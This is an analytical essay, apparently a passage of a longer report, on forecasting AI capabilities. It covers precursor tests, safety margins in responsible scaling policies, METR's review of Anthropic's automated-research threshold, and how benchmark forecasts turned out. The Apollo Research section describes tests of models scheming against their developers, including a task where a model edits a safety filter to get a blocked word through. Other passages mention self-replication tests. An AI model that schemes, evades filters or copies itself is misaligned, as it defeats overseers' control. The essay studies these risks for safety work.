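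If a company tries a model on 200 famous problems and the model solves three, the company will probably announce only those three. Outsiders would see the same record from a company whose model tried only three problems and solved them all, although the success rates are 1.5% and 100%. This selective reporting doesn't weaken the claim that a model solved a given problem, but it makes any estimate of the model's success rate nearly worthless. Anthropic did disclose Claude's failure in August, but in a post about an unexpected success on a related problem.

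Developers are also more likely to publish results in harmless fields. A proof is good publicity, but no responsible developer would publish a working weapons protocol or an attack on an unfixed software flaw. The public record will therefore tend to contain the clearest evidence about models' abilities in mathematics and much less about their abilities in biology, whatever the models can do.

Much of the evidence comes from companies that want investors to see powerful models and regulators to see controlled ones. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures on merged code were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after the company filed to go public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold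 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

Critics and alarmed employees have reasons to stress danger, and employees who find the new models unremarkable have little reason to call a journalist. Admissions that hurt the speaker, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked another company, usually deserve more weight. But that disclosure also advertised how capable the models were.

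A lack of reports that a model has some ability can be evidence that it doesn't, if many people would have noticed the ability and had reason to mention it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found a survey of the company's staff too small and too poorly framed to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR still accepted that conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. Opus 4.6 had many users who could have reported this. A lack of reports about an unreleased model is weaker evidence, because its only users are its developer's staff, who may not be free to talk about it.

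## Warning-sign tests and safety margins

Developers have to make decisions about models that don't exist yet. A model can cause harm before its release, so tests on the finished model may come too late. Since 2023, leading developers have published policies that use the current model's test results to set rules for the next one. The early policies relied on a *precursor*, an easier ability that should appear before a dangerous one. They also relied on a *safety margin*, the gap left between the level of ability that triggers action and the level thought dangerous.

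### Choosing a warning sign

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure. Evaluators first work out how a future model could cause harm. They pick abilities they expect a model to gain before it could cause that harm, design tasks that test for them, and try to get the current model to do the tasks. If a model succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions.

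For the water utility, the harm is an attack by someone with no security background. The precursor might be the first ten steps of the simulated 20-step break-in, and the developer might agree to act once a model completes them in half of its attempts. If A reaches that rate, the developer improves the security around its models' weights and builds better filters for hacking requests before training B. Otherwise, it goes on to train B.

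If model A passes the test, that is direct evidence that it has the precursor. When A fails, the developer draws a much bigger conclusion, that the stronger model B won't be dangerous before the next round of tests. This follows only if every model must gain the precursor before it can carry out the attack. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify such an assumption. A model that talks an engineer into revealing a password may not need the first ten steps.

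Weak elicitation also delays the warning. Suppose a poor set-up hides 1.2 log-odds of A's ability at each step, the amount a better set-up added for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software bugs. With the slope and pace used in the forecast for B (0.14 log-odds per index point and 14 points a year), the warning would come about seven months late.

### Effective compute and the sixfold margin

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and expressed the safety margin in *effective compute*. This measure counts better training methods as if they were extra computation:

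effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency from better methods

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A developer that counted only raw compute would record a threefold increase and might test too late.

Anthropic's 2023 scheme had a red line, the dangerous level itself, and a yellow line, a test result that a model should reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the red line. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of improvements made after the main training run.

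Suppose a model with effective compute C just misses the yellow line. If the margin is right, no model below 6C is dangerous. The next test comes at 4C at the latest, so at least one test should fall between the yellow line and the red one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the times are

sixfold growth: 12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 9.8 months

fourfold growth: 12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

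In the worst case, the fourfold rule would leave Anthropic only about two months between the warning sign and the dangerous capability. Testing every three months would leave nearly seven months. If progress were twice as fast, the sixfold margin would last less than five months.

The sixfold margin was hard to justify, partly because effective compute varies by ability. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the same improvements were equivalent to far more compute on mathematics than on science questions. A sixfold margin could therefore be ample for one dangerous ability, while a single new technique could eliminate it for another.

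The position of the yellow line also caused confusion. One of the first policy's tests concerned a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and a model passed if it could do half of the tasks at least 10% of the time. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it treated passing as the yellow line, while some readers of the policy thought passing marked the dangerous level. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic calls Anthropic's reading incorrect and is told that the difference is one of terminology. But if passing marks the dangerous level, the warning should have come for a model with a sixth of the effective compute, so the two readings differ by the whole safety margin.

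In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and a rule that testers should use 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic explained in its policy's change log that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

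### When the warning comes too late

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish three possible timings. In the intended case, a test detects the precursor early enough for the developer to act before the dangerous ability appears. In the second, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests, so a model can become dangerous before the next test. In the third, the two appear together, so there is no warning period.

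The 20-step break-in shows how easily a developer can misjudge the gap. The example again assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, and it counts a model as dangerous when it completes all 20 in half of its attempts. Such a model must succeed at each step 96.6% of the time, since 0.966 to the power of 20 is about 0.5. To complete the first ten steps in half of its attempts, a model needs a success rate of 93.3% per step. The difference is 0.71 in log-odds, or about 5 index points.

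| Precursor, completed in half of attempts | Warning at 14 index points a year | Warning at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 steps | 8.8 months | 4.4 months |
| First 10 steps | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| First 15 steps | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |

Suppose the developer tests every six months. If the precursor is the first five steps, then at the ordinary pace of progress a test always catches it with at least 2.8 months left to act. If the precursor is the first ten steps, which look like a natural halfway mark, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than six months. Assuming the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, the model has about a 27% chance of becoming dangerous before the next test, or about 64% at double the pace.

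The developer also needs time to build safeguards. If that takes three months, it has to test at least every 5.8 months (8.8 − 3), even with the five-step precursor. It could choose an even easier precursor, but the test would then flag many models that are nowhere near dangerous, for example because they always get stuck at step 12.

More frequent tests don't help when the precursor and the danger have a common cause. When the model in the earlier example learns to retry failed steps, its chance of completing the first ten rises from 11% to 66%, and its chance of completing all 20 rises at the same time from 1% to 44%. By the time a test detects the warning sign, the model is already close to the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even a better elicitation method could have this effect, and a developer or an attacker can apply one to a finished model between any two tests.

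How bad this is depends on the threat. If the worry is that people will misuse B, its developer can still catch the ability by testing B thoroughly before release, provided nobody has stolen the weights. But tests after training may come too late if B might act on its own, because training and internal use could be dangerous too.

### Apollo Research's check on its own precursors

Evaluators seldom check whether their precursor tests predicted anything. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is an exception. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. In May 2024, Apollo built tests for two abilities that scheming should require and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December, it published tests of scheming itself, which let it compare the two sets.

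One group of precursor tests measured whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a particular word, notice that a safety filter was blocking the word, and remove it from the filter's list. The other group measured whether a model could keep track of what someone else knows. For instance, it had to order supplies for a gender reveal party without letting the user find out the baby's sex early from the doctor's email. In the scheming tests, the model had a goal, discovered that its developers or users wanted something else, and had the opportunity to deceive or undermine them. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

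Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a published measure of the models' general intelligence, so general intelligence can account for about 67% of the variation in those scores (the square of the correlation). For scheming scores, the correlation was only 0.412, or about 17% of the variation, and was not statistically significant. The precursor tests seem to have largely measured general intelligence, which was a poor guide to the scheming scores.

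Apollo then tested whether precursor scores predicted scheming scores. A straight-line fit explained little of the variation, though it explained more for the easy versions than for the medium and hard ones. Apollo also tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, looking for a usable rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs missed few models, but these were often nearly trivial because they set the scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs failed to flag models that scored above the scheming threshold.

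The hard precursor tests were the least useful as warning signs, and Apollo describes them as neutral or actively misleading. They often depended on one unexpected insight, such as realising that something was altering the model's output, so even very capable models scored zero. A developer who relied on them could have received no warning about a model that did well on the scheming tests.

Apollo calls this a research note, less rigorous than a paper. The scheming tests measure partly whether a model *can* scheme and partly whether it is inclined to, and a test of ability can't be expected to predict inclination well. The result may therefore be too pessimistic about precursors for hacking or biology, where ability and inclination are easier to separate. It may be too optimistic in another respect, because Apollo knew both sets of scores when it looked for thresholds, whereas a developer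 has to choose a threshold before anyone can measure the dangerous ability.

Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability itself wherever possible. Even when weak models would all fail a direct test, a developer can get some warning from partial scores and repeated attempts, without substituting an easier task.

### What an unreliable alarm is worth

A precursor test can be useful even if it is unreliable. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a test raises an alarm for 70% of models whose successors turn out to be dangerous and 20% of models whose successors do not. If the developer initially thinks B has a 30% chance of being dangerous, an alarm raises that estimate to 60% (0.21 divided by 0.35), and no alarm lowers it to about 14% (0.09 divided by 0.65). A sensible developer would prepare quite differently in the two cases.

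A warning-sign test is harder to use well when it finds no warning sign. A 14% chance may be acceptable if the worst outcome is an embarrassing product, but not if it is a serious attack on the water supply. Apollo takes roughly this position, since it found its precursors clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions but did not call them worthless. Barnett and Thiergart agree that developers should probably run such tests even when they can't justify the underlying assumptions, but object to using the results to argue that a model is safe.

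Adding a second precursor helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests like the one above would both miss a dangerous successor 9% of the time, but at least one would raise a false alarm 36% of the time. If both tests miss the danger because the testers used poor tools, the second adds almost nothing.

A fixed threshold also gives people something to agree on in advance. Barnett and Thiergart count this among the uses of evaluations because a shared reference point can help build support for safety requirements. In its 2024 reflections on its first policy, Anthropic said that having a clear policy had helped it set priorities. A threshold can provide these benefits without being in exactly the right place, as long as the developer keeps to it.

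### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025, they could not make this case for Claude Opus 4.

The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, and the 2.5-fold uplift in its trial on planning to acquire biological weapons was inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had taken effect earlier that month, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Because Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, it released the model with the stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3. These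 include classifiers that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and tighter security for the model's weights.

This kind of rule makes the safety margin depend on the quality of the evidence. In the earlier example, the chance that B has a dangerous capability was 15% after a careless test found nothing and 2% after a thorough one did. If the developer must add safeguards whenever the chance is above 5%, it has to add them after the careless test but not after the thorough one. This gives it more reason to test well than a fixed score limit would, because a developer can stay below a fixed limit by testing badly.

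The rule was relatively easy to follow for Opus 4 because the safeguards existed and Anthropic could sell the model with them. If the restrictions had been unnecessary, Anthropic would have blocked some requests from legitimate users and wasted some work. Acting on the same uncertainty is a far greater burden when nobody has built adequate safeguards, because then the developer has to stop.

### How the policies differ now

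Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because, it argues, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic employee, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

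The version in force since July 2026 has no numerical margin or fixed list of tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. The extra analysis matters when progress is fast, because if effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, it would grow ninefold in six months, which is more than the old margin.

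Google DeepMind and OpenAI both started with the idea of a safety buffer, which Google DeepMind's 2024 framework discussed explicitly and OpenAI's relied on implicitly, according to Barnett and Thiergart. Google DeepMind's 2025 version kept a recognisable form of the precursor method, with early-warning tests meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. OpenAI's 2025 version used two levels for each kind of risk. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. Compared with Google DeepMind's approach, OpenAI's put more weight on when safeguards must be ready and less on leaving enough time between tests.

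### The dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a warning sign has appeared. A developer can meet it if its models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If the old rate was ninefold growth in effective compute a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold, because each year would bring two years' worth of progress.

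Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July 2026. Under the revision, the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level, because such a trend might continue without accelerating further. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect AI improving itself at a growing rate, but it also means that a model could have a great deal of the dangerous ability without meeting the threshold.

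In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident" in this than before. METR reviewed the section on automated research and read a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

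The two judgements are compatible because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that it can respond while the risk is still low. If METR had found that the risk was already high when the threshold had only just been crossed, the threshold would have been too high.

The disagreement was also narrower than it may sound. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, while METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No available measurement of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A policy with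 a safety margin would have required some action at perhaps 1.5, so the exact figure would have mattered much less. Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

METR had raised a related problem in the spring, in response to Anthropic's February argument that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected that this overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. A developer that waits for full automation may get its warning after most of the acceleration has happened. Measuring the pace of progress avoids that mistake, but the measurements come late, because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time its scores show faster progress.

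Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how quickly its view changed. On 26 October, as Zinner recounts, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are consistent because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

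Others thought the evidence was already sufficient. On 6 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on METR's separate finding of a roughly twofold acceleration.

The word "expect" in the policy lets Anthropic act before lagging measurements show that the threshold has been met. It also makes the threshold depend on a forecast about unreleased models, with the difficulties of such forecasts. Outsiders can't check this forecast because METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the filing omits the models' identities, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, and a date.

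Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. Anthropic commits to delaying development, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, Anthropic can choose whether to pause. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports.

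## How predictions about particular models turned out

Anthropic kept its forecast for its future models private, but other forecasters have published numbers and dates, and some of those dates have passed.

### Coding and hacking scores for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 from release dates and Elo ratings. Their forecast for weak elicitation used only their own runs of 17 models with one simple set of tools, and their forecast for strong elicitation added the best scores from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On the 40 exercises of Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%, respectively.

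*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the scores that developers reported for their own models. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified by January were 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2, so the forecast for strong elicitation was about six points too high. An error of that size is ordinary for this method, which missed by about 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tried it on past data. The developers used their own set-ups, so their scores don't test the 54% forecast.

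OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to *How good is Mythos?*, OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The benchmark has 500 problems, so if no model can fairly solve those 82, the highest fair score is 83.6%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could reach 100%. A curve capped at 83.6% could not have overshot the January result by more than three points.

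They also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The forecast was more accurate about the score than about skill at fixing bugs, because to score 93.9% the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have memorised some solutions, though Anthropic says this was not the main reason for the model's improvement, or it may have become good at guessing what the tests required.

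*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was further off. It predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that models had only reached about 75%. In Donahue's list, no model passes 85% until Mythos Preview, more than seven months after the scenario's date.

Hacking scores, by contrast, clearly rose faster than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected models with strong elicitation to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They also forecast 66% for January 2026, so a steady rise between the two forecasts (0.14 in log-odds each month) implies about 75% in April. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview, announced that month, essentially saturated the benchmark, scoring about as high as the test can usefully measure. This doesn't show how accurate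 the January forecast was. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative.

They were probably too conservative about AI research as well. They forecast a RE-Bench score of 0.73 for January and expected agents to reach 1, the level of human experts, around December. METR uses five RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon tests but scores them as pass or fail. Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 25% on the four tasks it did not always pass. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged about 97% on the same four. Pass rates are not comparable with the forecast scores, and four tasks are very few, but such a large jump in under three months doesn't fit a slow rise to expert level by December.

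### The time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Donahue predicted how long a task Mythos Preview could complete, before METR had published a figure. Donahue took 19 earlier models that had both a METR time horizon and a general capability score, and fitted curves relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. The score was calculated much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but from developers' self-reported benchmark results. Opus 4.6 had a score of 177.0 and a horizon of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview scored 186.6, and both a straight line and a quadratic curve fitted to the 14 reasoning-era models gave a predicted horizon of about 16 hours.

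METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This is much weaker evidence for the method than its apparent close match to the prediction suggests.

The main reason is that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model with a true horizon of 40 hours might have got the same result of "at least 16 hours". The test could have shown that Donahue's prediction was far too high, but it was unlikely to show that the prediction was too low.

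The interval also includes most of Donahue's other estimates. A power law fitted to all 19 models gave 10.1 hours, an S-curve 11.8 and a quadratic curve 27.1. Predictions from single benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours. METR's interval excludes only the lowest single-benchmark prediction and a cubic curve's estimate of 7.7 hours. Even if METR's best estimate had been exactly 16 hours, a result this uncertain would favour a prediction of 16 hours over one of 27 by less than two to one. The interval also includes 12 hours, which would mean no improvement on Opus 4.6.

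A forecaster could have made nearly the same prediction without any benchmark scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the best models' horizons. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, so extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 12 × √2, or about 17 hours. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the capability score improved the prediction.

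Donahue and METR assessed different versions of Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version in March, while Donahue used scores for the version Anthropic described in April, which Epoch AI found much stronger at hacking. The horizons in the regression are also uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without its public tasks, and Donahue's regression line predicts about 9 hours for that model. If Mythos Preview exceeded the line's prediction by as much as Opus 4.6 did, its horizon would be about 21 hours, which fits METR's result just as well.

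Regressions of this kind treat every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relation is close to a straight line. This supports Donahue's decision to rely on recent models, most of which had horizons above 30 minutes.

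A forecast of the trend is easier to check than a forecast for one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

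Another forecast looked too low within two months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, Cotra judged this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. METR's old tasks could not have shown which forecast was better, but METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America.

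### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Someone extending the trend in models since early 2025 would have expected a model this good at hacking in about November 2026 rather than April, with a 90% interval of July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

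*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different conclusion in May. Pooling the cyber tests then available, it estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and probably no more than 2.6 months. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, in which a model has to crash a program by using a flaw described to it. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend.

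Epoch AI's June analysis could include two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which the best models still had room to improve. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym is nearly saturated. CyberGym gives no credit for crashing the program through a flaw other than the intended one, and its instructions don't make this very clear. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some kind of crash at least 95% of the time. If Epoch AI is right, two models with very different abilities could both score a little over 80%. The later estimate is therefore probably the better one, though three months ahead would also be consistent with it.

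The estimate of "seven months ahead in cyber" mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws. There is less evidence of a jump in skill at finding them. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to companies searching for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much computation. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A regulator would be going beyond the evidence to apply the estimate to every part of an attack.

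Whether the model's general ability also jumped depends on the comparison. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models, which is about five months of progress at that line's rate of 13.6 points a year. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's score on Epoch AI's public scale at 160.4, only about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to nearly four months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer coding benchmark and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimated lead to two months.

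Part of the difference may come from which developers' models each trend line includes. If Anthropic had been behind its rivals and caught up, its own trend would show a jump even though the industry's did not. The size of the lead also depends on how models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* used the public release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which was still not generally available four weeks later. Dating it four weeks later would remove about a month of its lead, which is the whole lead in the lower estimate.

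In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly to claims that a model made a big leap. Nobody has shown that a point of AI capability is the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree of temperature is. Measuring how many months ahead of the trend a model arrived doesn't avoid the problem, because the trend line used to predict the date may be straight on one scale and curved on another.

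Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored about 1.0 points above the old line on Anthropic's index, well within the normal error. A forecaster who had concluded that all of Anthropic's models were now 5.8 points above the line would have overestimated its score by nearly five points, or about four months of progress. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and came out too soon afterwards to benefit much from it. Its score shows that the old line still worked for the Opus series that spring, but doesn't show that Anthropic's next flagship would return to that line. A forecaster who knew only the developer and the month could have predicted one of these models correctly while being five months off on the other.

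### Claude Fable 5.2 in November

The next flagship, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June, close to the trend. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. Extending the trend line from September 2024 at 14 points a year gives about 167 for that date, so the model was seven points, or about six months, ahead of the trend.

Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Fable 5 after five months, a pace of about 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the real pace could plausibly have been anywhere from 17 to 38 points a year. But the high score is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's models, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days.

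METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Adding five months of progress at that pace to Fable 5's score gives 173.6, which would have been an almost perfect forecast. However, METR published the estimate only four days before the release and had considered an early version of the same underlying model in its assessment. The agreement shows that the internal and public measurements are consistent, but not that anyone could have predicted the score in June.

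The score is also a poor guide to how well the model would do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How large the errors were, and in which direction

The table includes both forecasts published in advance and comparisons that analysts made afterwards by extending an old trend. The comparisons are weaker evidence about how well forecasting works, because the analyst can choose the benchmarks and the starting date after seeing the result.

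| Quantity | Published in advance? | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | Yes | 85% | About 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Yes | 87% | 80.9% |
| 90% on Cybench | Yes | December 2026 | Nearly saturated in April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, time horizon | Yes | 16 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| Mythos Preview, hacking | No | On trend | 1 to 7 months ahead |
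| Mythos Preview, general ability | No | On trend | 1 to 2 months ahead (public scale), 5 to 7 (Anthropic's) |
| Opus 4.7, general ability | No | On trend | About 1 month ahead |
| Fable 5.2, general ability | No | 167 | 174, about 6 months ahead |

General ability is probably easier to predict than hacking, though these cases barely support that. An average over many benchmarks smooths out the effect of extra training in one field, while a hacking score does not. Mythos Preview's lead of one or two months in general ability and seven in hacking seems to fit, but the two figures come from different analysts. *How good is Mythos?* applied similar methods to both and found a slightly smaller lead in hacking than in general ability. Fable 5.2's lead in general ability was also almost as large as the lead Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview in hacking. None of these cases concerns biological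 weapons, where a forecaster would have even less evidence.

The errors tend to be underestimates, especially in 2026. Most of the clear overestimates are from 2025, and both of those in the table concern SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty problems held scores down. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes another overestimate. Arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 had seemed good, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes.

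Forecasters can also overestimate what a high score means in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. Similarly, Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The same forecast could therefore be too low for exploiting software flaws, where a computer can check the result, and far too high for work that depends on judgement.

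The evidence for a lean towards underestimation is also weaker than it looks from the number of rows. Three of the eight rows concern Mythos Preview, five concern Anthropic's models, and the 2026 underestimates may all reflect the same acceleration. If there are only about three independent cases, all three would err in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. People also write more about models that break a trend than about models that follow it. There were several detailed analyses of whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but analysts had much less reason to write one about an on-trend model like Fable 5.

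The regulator can use the size of these errors to estimate a range for model B. The earlier forecast put B's index at 164 and its score on the hacking exercises at 64%. An error of half a year, like the one for Fable 5.2, would move the index by seven points. B's predicted score would then be about 83% if it is ahead of the trend, or 40%, the same as A's, if it is behind. The recent errors are a reason to prepare for the upper half of that range, and even the 83% figure does not account for a jump in hacking ability alone.

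## When the evidence supports saying that a capability exists

The forecast for B is a range of scores, but a public statement about B is usually a claim such as "B can carry out serious cyberattacks" or "B cannot". The two claims need different kinds of evidence, and results from A support either one less well than results from B would.

### One success against many failures

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as reliable success under *some* set of conditions. By this definition, testers can establish that a model has a capability by finding one combination of prompt, tools and settings under which it reliably succeeds. If they try fifty combinations without success, they have ruled out only those fifty, and the model may still succeed under another.

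The success also has to be reliable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the user asks. It would eventually print a working attack, but nobody would conclude that it can hack. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat a single hand-picked success as weak evidence and repeated success on varied tasks as strong evidence. A success is *verified* when testers have repeated it on new versions of the task and checked the results.

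*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of evidence that a model has a capability with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model has the capability divided by its probability if it doesn't. If a procedure produces false successes 1% of the time, a reproduced success has a ratio of about 100, which would raise the estimated probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 98%. If a model rarely displays a capability it has, a failure is almost as likely with the capability as without it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes.

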